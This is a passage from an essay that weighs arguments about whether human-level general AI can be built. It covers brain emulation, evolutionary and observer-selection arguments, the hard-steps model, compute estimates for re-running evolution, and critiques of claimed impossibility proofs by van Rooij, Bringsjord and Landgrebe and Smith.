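The evidence from drugs is less discouraging for general AI than for someone who hopes to live on as an upload. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might have a different personality from the original, as if it were permanently on medication. But plenty of people on antidepressants can do chemistry and draft contracts, and an emulation that could do the same would be a general AI even if it were a poor copy of the person. Larger errors could leave it effectively drunk or insane, as the post warns, and therefore useless. The thread's premise therefore holds only if the brain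 tolerates drugs, injuries and wide individual variation but does not tolerate any simplification that would make it feasible to run on a computer. Nobody has shown that the brain is like this, although nobody has yet produced the emulation that would rule it out.

Even if human brains sit at a local maximum, as the remaining objection suggests they might, a faithful copy of one would be as capable as the original, so the objection can't rule out a first general AI. A local maximum would only make the copies hard to improve. Chalmers still expected emulations to speed up the search for greater intelligence, by running faster or in large clusters, by being modified, or by teaching us how brains work.

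Emulation would also make a hill much easier to explore. An experimenter could save a copy of the emulation, change it, test it and go back to the saved version, whereas surgeons can't try a thousand changes to a living patient's cortex and undo the 999 that fail. Doing this to something that may be a person raises moral problems, however. If all the small changes failed, the experimenter could try large ones. Most of those would fail too, but as in Thompson's search, one success is enough, and nobody has to know beforehand which change will work.

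## What the evolution of intelligence says about the difficulty

Chalmers's other argument for his first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who can plan, can probably produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument since 1976, by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought brains likewise show that thinking machines are possible.

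If this argument works, general AI can't be as difficult as the barrier claim requires. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divided it into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then engineers won't find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
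4. If engineers don't find it extremely difficult, they will probably build it before too long.

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that evolution would produce intelligence on most planets with life, without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and are willing to grant the fourth, so the second and third remain in question.

### From evolution to engineering

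The barrier claim is compatible with the second premise but not the third. Its defender can accept that evolution produces intelligence on many planets and still say that engineers will never build it, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years.

Shulman and Bostrom don't try to prove the third premise. They say it depends on optimism about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers in particular, and that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They also point out that too much optimism would make the argument unnecessary, because if researchers can solve even extremely difficult problems, nobody needs to show that building general AI is easier than that.

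Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, offer some outside evidence. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are all harder for evolution than for a modern civilisation. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it can only explore small random changes that improve fitness. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theories and can plan ahead. Shulman concludes that if evolution can produce something, this puts an upper bound on its difficulty, and that it should be much easier than that for us, though our advantage may vary from problem to problem.

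How hard it is for engineers to match what evolution has produced varies. A mouse can find food, heal its wounds and reproduce, and no engineer can build a machine that does all three. Engineers could build aeroplanes because flight has a compact theory, which let them ignore most of the details of a bird. If intelligence is a large collection of tricks, as the engineer in the LessWrong thread suggested, it may be more like the mouse. But the barrier claim is about what people will never do, and a few centuries of failing to build a mouse is weak evidence about that.

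### Luck that every observer shares

An observation selection effect complicates the second premise, which looks almost trivial because evolution did produce us. This bias arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In the first, intelligence has many workable designs and a smooth path of small improvements leads to them, so most planets with life eventually produce something like us. In the second, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. The observable universe would then almost certainly contain no intelligent life, but in a large enough universe it would still arise somewhere. In both scenarios, every civilisation that wonders about its origins finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

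Bats evolved sonar, which is good evidence that sonar isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same argument doesn't work for intelligence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed question in probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room number is ten or lower.

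According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, the reference class. Here the group is everyone the coin toss created. If the coin landed heads, everyone has a number of ten or lower, but if it landed tails only 1% of people do. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you look at your number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds are even.

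Under self-sampling, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, you are certain to find yourself on a planet where intelligence evolved in either scenario, so finding this out favours neither. Under self-indication, the odds of the easy scenario relative to the hard one rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it contains that many times more planets with observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy scenario would still be favoured by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶.

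That conclusion is suspiciously strong for one based on almost no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same rule has other odd results. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. The rule can also make people nearly certain that they live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could vastly outnumber the rest. This would support the third premise as well as the second, because whoever ran so many simulations would probably have advanced AI. But an argument that we live in a simulation is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that people can build a general AI.

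A more recent objection is that self-sampling dismisses good evidence. Whitmire made this objection about the origin of life, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises it. The physicist Brandon Carter had assumed that the probability of life on Earth is 1 whether life arises easily or not, since otherwise we wouldn't be here to ask. Whitmire replies that we should judge how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, and that probability is much higher if life arises easily. The same reasoning would apply to intelligence. However, it treats Earth as if somebody had picked it in advance to see what would happen there, and the two sides disagree about whether it matters that nobody did.

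### Clever animals on other branches

Even under self-sampling, we can learn something about how hard intelligence is to evolve from whether it evolved outside our own line of ancestors, because our existence guarantees only that we find it within that line.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it suggests that getting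 from a simple nervous system to an animal that learns and uses tools doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The evolution of human intelligence could still have depended on luck in three ways. First, the worm from which humans, crows and octopuses descend already had neurons. All animals with eyes inherited some of the same light-sensitive proteins and control genes from a common ancestor, and animals may similarly have inherited something that makes brains easy to enlarge. Second, the brains of crows and octopuses may work in a way that can't be extended to the human level, just as a chess program is no basis for a general AI. Third, the luck may have come after the stage that crows and octopuses have reached, since no other living species has human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans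 have occupied the niche, and all other hominins are extinct.

If evolution needed luck to produce the worm's nervous system, that luck would matter least to engineers, who can dissect and record from as many living neurons as they like. A lucky step between apes and humans would be more worrying, because engineers have no intermediate design to study, only the human brain itself.

### Hard steps

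The timing of evolution is some evidence of how many lucky steps it took. In 1983 Carter compared the time evolution took to produce us (about 4.5 billion years on current figures) with how long Earth can support life (now estimated at about 5.6 billion years). He asked how long intelligent observers would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely. This average has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

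In the "hard steps" model, evolution has to pass through a few steps in order, each of which would take longer on average than the time available on the planet. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example in which people try to pick five locks in a row by trial and error within an hour, and we hear only about those who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the successes, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones all take roughly the same time, between 0.2 and 0.35 hours. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones.

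The chance that n hard steps are all complete by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the lucky planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. For Earth, t/T is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 22% of lucky planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is about 3 in 10 billion.

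There were probably few hard steps. Carter first proposed one or two, when he thought Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, and revisited the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hard steps also tend to be spread evenly over a planet's history, so it is very unlikely that more than one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

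However, the model limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Five steps that each had a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of happening in time would produce the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ scenario, and their dates would look much the same as if each had a 1 in 10 chance.

There may not have been any hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But the first organisms to make such a change may have taken over the niche and shut out later ones, or others may have made it too and died out without a trace. For example, biologists long believed that only one lineage had ever turned a captured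 bacterium into a permanent, photosynthetic part of its cells, until they recognised that the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* had apparently done the same about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out in the distant past, we probably wouldn't know.

Mills and colleagues also explain why we arrived so late. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago. Earth has therefore been fit for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for a long delay, but the lack of oxygen is a good one. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres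 should be common among Earth-like planets of sufficient age.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but still includes hard steps. By his account, roughly half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen in the air, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the rise of large animals. With such delays included, the model suggests two or three hard steps.

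Most of these steps are irrelevant to AI. Engineers don't need to invent photosynthesis or complex cells, because they have electricity and computers. If the only hard steps came before the first brains, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still fairly easy to build. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains themselves would support the claim that general AI could be too hard for even augmented humans to build.

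Language may have been one of the hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that the two truly hard transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without molecules to read it, but cells build those molecules from instructions in the code, so the two had to develop together. Language has a similar problem, since a new symbol is useless until somebody else can interpret it. Even if the conjecture is correct, AI developers can avoid both problems. Their computers already run code, and they train networks on human-written text, so the networks learn a language without having to invent one.

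*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes a possibility that would be worse for engineers. Human intelligence may have an easy part, which evolution can improve gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the design's complexity. Animals would have used a crude substitute for the hard part for a long time, until the real one appeared by sheer luck and replaced it. A single step of this kind after the human and chimpanzee lineages split would fit the timing evidence, and engineers who had matched a chimpanzee would still have most of the work ahead of them.

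This is coherent, but there is little reason to believe it. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. The crude substitute would count as a precursor, so the finding doesn't refute the model. But biologists don't usually find large, complicated mechanisms that appear all at once.

### The cost of re-running evolution

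One version of the evolutionary argument doesn't need the third premise. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, engineers with enough computing power could repeat the search on a computer, as Thompson did for his circuit. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year.

One estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of intelligence starts with the number of neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running the simulation 10⁹ times faster than real time.

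The cost per neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic model of the cell's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Still more detailed models multiply that by up to 10,000, to about 10¹⁰ FLOPS. In the other direction, a model that treats groups of neurons as units could reduce the 1,000 FLOPS by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 1 and 10. The extremes are therefore

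10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOPS and 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The high end agrees with their inputs, but the low end seems to be a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress at the current rate wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply 10¹⁶ by about 10¹⁵, which almost reaches 10³¹ but falls clearly short of a low end of 10³⁴.

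A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year of computing at 10³¹ FLOPS comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, and a year at 10³⁴ FLOPS comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for an AI system. The lower figure for evolution is about 600 billion times as much, and the corrected figure is about 600 trillion times as much. Even if a training run were a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, the ratios would still be about 6 billion and 6 trillion. The world's AI chips, equivalent to 40 million H100s at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, would need about 240 billion years to perform 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

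But nobody would copy evolution so faithfully. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, but a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much past selection was driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also produces the same lethal mutations again and again. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with a graded series of tests, and stop simulating an animal once it had shown its ability.

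Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements would save many factors of ten but can't say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. The feasibility of the search depends on this number. Saving a factor of 10⁵ would leave the search at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still hopeless. Saving 10¹⁵ would reduce it to 3 × 10²⁶, less than the estimate for training Grok 4. Saving 10²⁵ would let a single H100 re-run the evolution of intelligence in half a minute, which is surely too optimistic.

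Some of the computing requirements could also be higher. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that counting the computation in brains leaves out the animals' environment, which a programmer would have to simulate and evolution did not. How much this adds depends on how detailed an environment must be to produce intelligence, which nobody knows. Suppose that simulating the brains takes 10²⁵ FLOPS at normal speed and that programmers use as much again for the environment. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is probably plenty for a decent imitation of physics. Divided among 10²¹ worm-sized animals, however, it is only 10,000 FLOPS each, which is not much for simulating everything an animal senses and touches.

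Re-running evolution would also take more computing power if intelligence evolved by luck. If evolution produces intelligence on only one living planet in a million, engineers should expect to re-run it about a million times. If the odds are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no achievable amount of computing power would be enough.

### Evolution as an upper bound

The best-known use of these numbers is in a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra was forecasting when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, she considered six biologically based hypotheses about how much computation this would take. One of these "biological anchors", the evolution anchor, assumes it would take as much computation as all nervous systems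 have performed since the first neurons.

Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was tiny and that its brain did about as much computation as a nematode worm's. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, she estimated that together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, although they counted insects rather than worms. The agreement is partly luck, since either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

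People who use the evolution anchor mostly treat it as an upper bound, because they expect engineers to find a method that needs less compute. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists criticisms in both directions. Marius Hobbhahn considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would give the anchor a weight of only 3%. Jennifer Lin argued that the estimate is too low because it leaves out the search for the right architecture. Evolution had to discover how to build a brain that can learn, and a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would achieve nothing if it started with a design that can't learn.

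Lin's point matters for the barrier claim because it brings back the possibility that humans will never think of the right architecture. A full simulation of evolution would avoid this problem by searching for architectures as well, but someone would have to decide which chemistry, bodies and surroundings to simulate.

Evolution sets a strict upper bound on the difficulty of general AI only if Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky and programmers can reproduce whatever made the process work. Some writers assert the bound simply because a blind process produced intelligence. Even if both conditions hold, the bound shows only that building general AI takes no more effort than re-running evolution. That much effort is certainly beyond builders with today's computers, so general AI could be beyond them too.

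But E is finite, and the barrier claim has no time limit. At the efficiency of an H100, which uses about 700 watts, 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²⁹ joules. That is roughly the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 40,000 years, or in everything the Sun emits in nine minutes. Chips a thousand times more efficient would need 40 years of the Earth's sunlight. A civilisation that lasted long enough to collect energy on this scale could run the search even if its scientists never learned how intelligence works.

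## Attempts to prove that human-level AI is out of reach

Estimates of what evolution required wouldn't matter if somebody had proved that people can't build a general AI. Several writers claim to have proved this, or to have come close. A commenter on *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* suggested checking whether such an argument would also rule out things that exist, such as brains. Evolution is also a good test case, and so are children, who learn to behave like the adults around them within a few years. An argument that would rule out any of these contains a mistake or is about some other problem.

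### A theorem about learning to act human

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published the best-known recent proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that making a human-like system by learning from data is "intractable", meaning that the work grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that nobody could finish it for those of real life. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't claim that general AI is impossible in principle.

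One attempted proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. A situation has at most n bits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. From the samples, Dr Ingenia has to find a program of length at most K that picks human-like behaviours in new situations.

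The standard for success is very low. If there are |B| possible behaviours and people might display |Bₛ| of them in situation s, a random choice is human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program only has to reach

|Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If people would choose one behaviour out of four and situations have 100 bits, a score of 26% could be enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, either. A small chance of finding one will do, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

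The other conditions are just as generous. The data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program certainly exists, and Dr Ingenia may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even then, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. You are given samples that each pair a string x of n bits with a single bit y, and you have to decide whether some short, fast program always predicts y from x or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

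If Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning, you could use it to answer:

1. Give the method the samples, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
2. Run it many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

All these steps are fast, so a fast method for learning human behaviour would also give a fast solution to a problem that supposedly has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

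They conclude from this that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of systems for a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because engineers who could efficiently make and join the pieces would have an efficient way to make the whole.

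### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, though they may be hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but almost all experts believe it, and the theorem assumes it.

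The best known methods for many NP-hard problems take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, n, for example as 2ⁿ. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a millisecond for n = 20, 13 days for n = 50 and about 40 trillion years for n = 100. If the method took n³ steps instead, n = 100 would take a millisecond. A computer a million times faster would only raise the size it could handle in 13 days from n = 50 to n = 70.

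If the resources needed to learn human behaviour grew like this, the theorem would limit augmented builders almost as much as unaided ones. Making them a million times more productive would let them handle situations whose descriptions are 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of text.

But people easily mistake other problems for exponentially hard ones. The LessWrong commenter who thought we can't find evolution's lucky combination again cited "P vs NP reasons" (P is the class of problems with fast solutions). Another commenter asked why we couldn't reverse-engineer the combination from the human brain, and was told that reverse-engineering is an almost perfect metaphor for solving an NP problem.

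A third person disagreed, comparing solving an NP problem to searching a haystack for a needle you would recognize on sight. Reverse-engineering, in this person's view, is more like trying to copy a machine that already finds needles quickly, when you have it in front of you and can see that it contains loops of copper wire and plugs into the wall. The defender of the metaphor replied that if an object takes k bits to describe, the number of possible objects grows exponentially with k, so finding the right one must be far harder still.

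This reply is mistaken because having many candidates doesn't necessarily make a search difficult. Another commenter in the thread noted that a number with n digits has exponentially many potential divisors, yet a computer can quickly establish whether it is prime. Trying the potential divisors of a 100-digit number one by one could take 10⁵⁰ attempts. However, if an odd number p is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so we know that 15 isn't prime without having found its divisors 3 and 5. A few composite numbers also pass this test, but since 2002 mathematicians have had a method that is fast and always correct.

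Nobody knows a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the divisors themselves. One question about the same set of candidates is therefore easy while another seems hard, because difficulty depends on whether the problem has structure that a method can exploit.

Someone who has a brain to copy doesn't need to search through all possible brains. Reading off k bits takes effort roughly proportional to k. That can still be an enormous amount of work, as brain mapping shows, and a designer can deliberately make copying harder. The defender of the metaphor had a friend, a professor of electrical engineering, who was trying to make computer chips harder to reverse-engineer. Such protection would have little point if chips were already exponentially hard to copy.

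### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

The proof of the 2024 theorem also overlooks the structure of human behaviour. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may be unrelated to it. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified this as the central flaw. A method could learn human behaviour quickly but learn nothing from those other samples, and then the proof would not reach a contradiction.

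The appendix to the original paper fixes the gap in the proof by requiring the method to work for any distribution of the data. Guerzhoy says the proof is then valid, but it is about a machine that can learn any easily computed pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that such a machine is unlikely to exist.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of chess games contains legal moves, and photographs have regularities that random dots don't. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being human. Guerzhoy points out that you could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and prove that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although programs have been doing so since 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell dark images from bright ones would be intractable.

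He compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-hard family. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, you have to make each statement in a set true or false so that a list of conditions is met. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if each condition involves only two statements, as in "A or B", you can solve it quickly, even though 100 statements still have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. You do this by following the consequences. If A is false, B must be true, which may settle C, and so on.

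Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting learning problem, and that human data might become much easier to learn from if it included the intermediate steps people write down. Other people can't predict the encrypted message without the key either, so failing to do so wouldn't put an AI below human level.

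A 2024 summary of a talk by van Rooij, published on the website Neerlandistiek, gives a more careful version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy could accept something close to this, because successful learning methods do make assumptions. He calls them inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that suit a method to some patterns and not others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias suited to natural images. But *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, repeats the conclusion without the qualification and again describes near-term systems as decoys.

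The unqualified version is difficult to reconcile with how children develop. Federico Adolfi, one of the theorem's co-authors, argues with van de Braak and Woensdregt in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (2024) that a plausible theory of the mind can't ultimately attribute to people any computation that has no efficient procedure. By that standard, whatever children do to become competent adults must be efficient. Evolution has given children suitable biases, but the theorem allowed Dr Ingenia any method, including one with those biases built in.

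Evolution had to find those biases, and it can't have done so with a search that grew exponentially with the length of a situation's description. The 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's estimate are about 2¹³⁶, so a search that took 2ⁿ steps for situations of n bits would have used them all at 136 bits, or 17 characters of text. People handle situations that take far longer to describe.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had an easier task than Dr Ingenia. Evolution didn't have to match anything, since human behaviour is whatever it happened to produce, while Dr Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't support the barrier claim, because the builders of a general AI only have to match what people can achieve, not how they behave. A chess program would fail Dr Ingenia's test by playing a brilliant move that no human would consider.

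Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that general AI is feasible. He allows that we may never discover good inductive biases for it, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that success is inevitable. The barrier claim could still be true, but the theorem is not evidence for it.

### Machines of a higher class

The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a different argument in "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle" (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's article. Theorists classify machines by which problems they can solve given unlimited time. Simple automata with a fixed memory are at the bottom. Above them are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Higher still are hypothetical machines that can solve problems no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing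 proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Bringsjord argued that a machine in one class can't produce a machine in a higher one. If a Turing machine could, by computation alone, create and run a solver for the halting problem, the two together would be a Turing machine that solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

This implies a limit on human-level AI only if human minds can compute things that ordinary computers can't. Bringsjord believes they can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued for a similar view from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chalmers replied that their arguments assume we know our own reasoning is sound, and that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Nobody has shown that a person can solve the halting problem in general, and people often can't tell whether a short program will stop.

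The assumption is also hard to reconcile with evolution. If a computer could in principle simulate evolution, then evolution is no higher than a Turing machine, and by Bringsjord's own rule it couldn't have produced minds that are higher than one. Someone who accepts both the rule and the assumption has to say that evolution, or whatever else produced us, is beyond computation too.

It is also not clear that builders would be unable to succeed. If human minds are physical and belong to a higher class than Turing machines, some physical mechanism puts them there, and engineers might copy it without using an ordinary computer. If human minds are no higher than Turing machines, the argument gives no reason why a computer couldn't match them. Differences in class also have little to do with differences in ability. Every computer built so far has a finite memory, so strictly speaking a pocket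 calculator and the largest supercomputer both belong to the lowest class.

Bringsjord's rule would apply to augmented builders' software, since adding computers to a team doesn't raise the class of the computers. But that matters only if general AI requires a higher class.

### Minds that no mathematics can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the boldest claim, that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence. They restate and defend the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence, in their view, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude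 that no computer will reproduce what these systems do.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, has parts that depend on one another, and keeps evolving, so the range of things it might do isn't fixed. Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on these systems being non-ergodic, which means that the average from following one case through time can differ from the average across many cases at once.

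They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has only 90% of the original amount, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with $100 has about 50 cents, although the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts.

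Machine learning has a related weakness. A network that makes few errors on its training examples will continue to do so only if later situations resemble them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that life and conversation keep producing new kinds of situations, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate. This is a real problem for AI developers, but the gamble doesn't show that it is insoluble, because the gamble is non-ergodic and anyone can still analyse it by hand. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example is too simple to generalise, and that real complex systems lack the recurring patterns that a model needs.

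However, Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. They are strict materialists, so they must accept that a physical system can have this ability. Every child is such a system, and learns from a small and unrepresentative sample of the past. A changing world therefore can't make intelligence impossible for all physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that nobody can find out how brains cope and make a computer do the same.

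Landgrebe and Smith answer two general arguments that human-level AI must be possible. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply, correctly, that this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. The second relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture, and add that applying it to a brain would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles. They also argue that even an exact simulation would follow just one of the brain's possible paths and wouldn't predict an open environment.

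The point about particles is a good objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but no emulation project proposes that. The point about paths seems mistaken. A person's life also follows one path, and people are intelligent without fully predicting their environment, so a simulation that did as well as a person would be a general AI.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) reviews the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. His main criticism is that the book confuses two meanings of "cannot": that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim and compare it to Turing's result on the halting problem. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a solution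 exists, and Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, only surveys of current methods and appeals to the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Rapaport also doubts that a general AI needs the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and people also miss puns and misjudge emergencies. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. All models have to leave things out, he says, because an agent that tried to take account of everything could never act. A balloonist, for example, is better off without a description of every atom of gas in the balloon.

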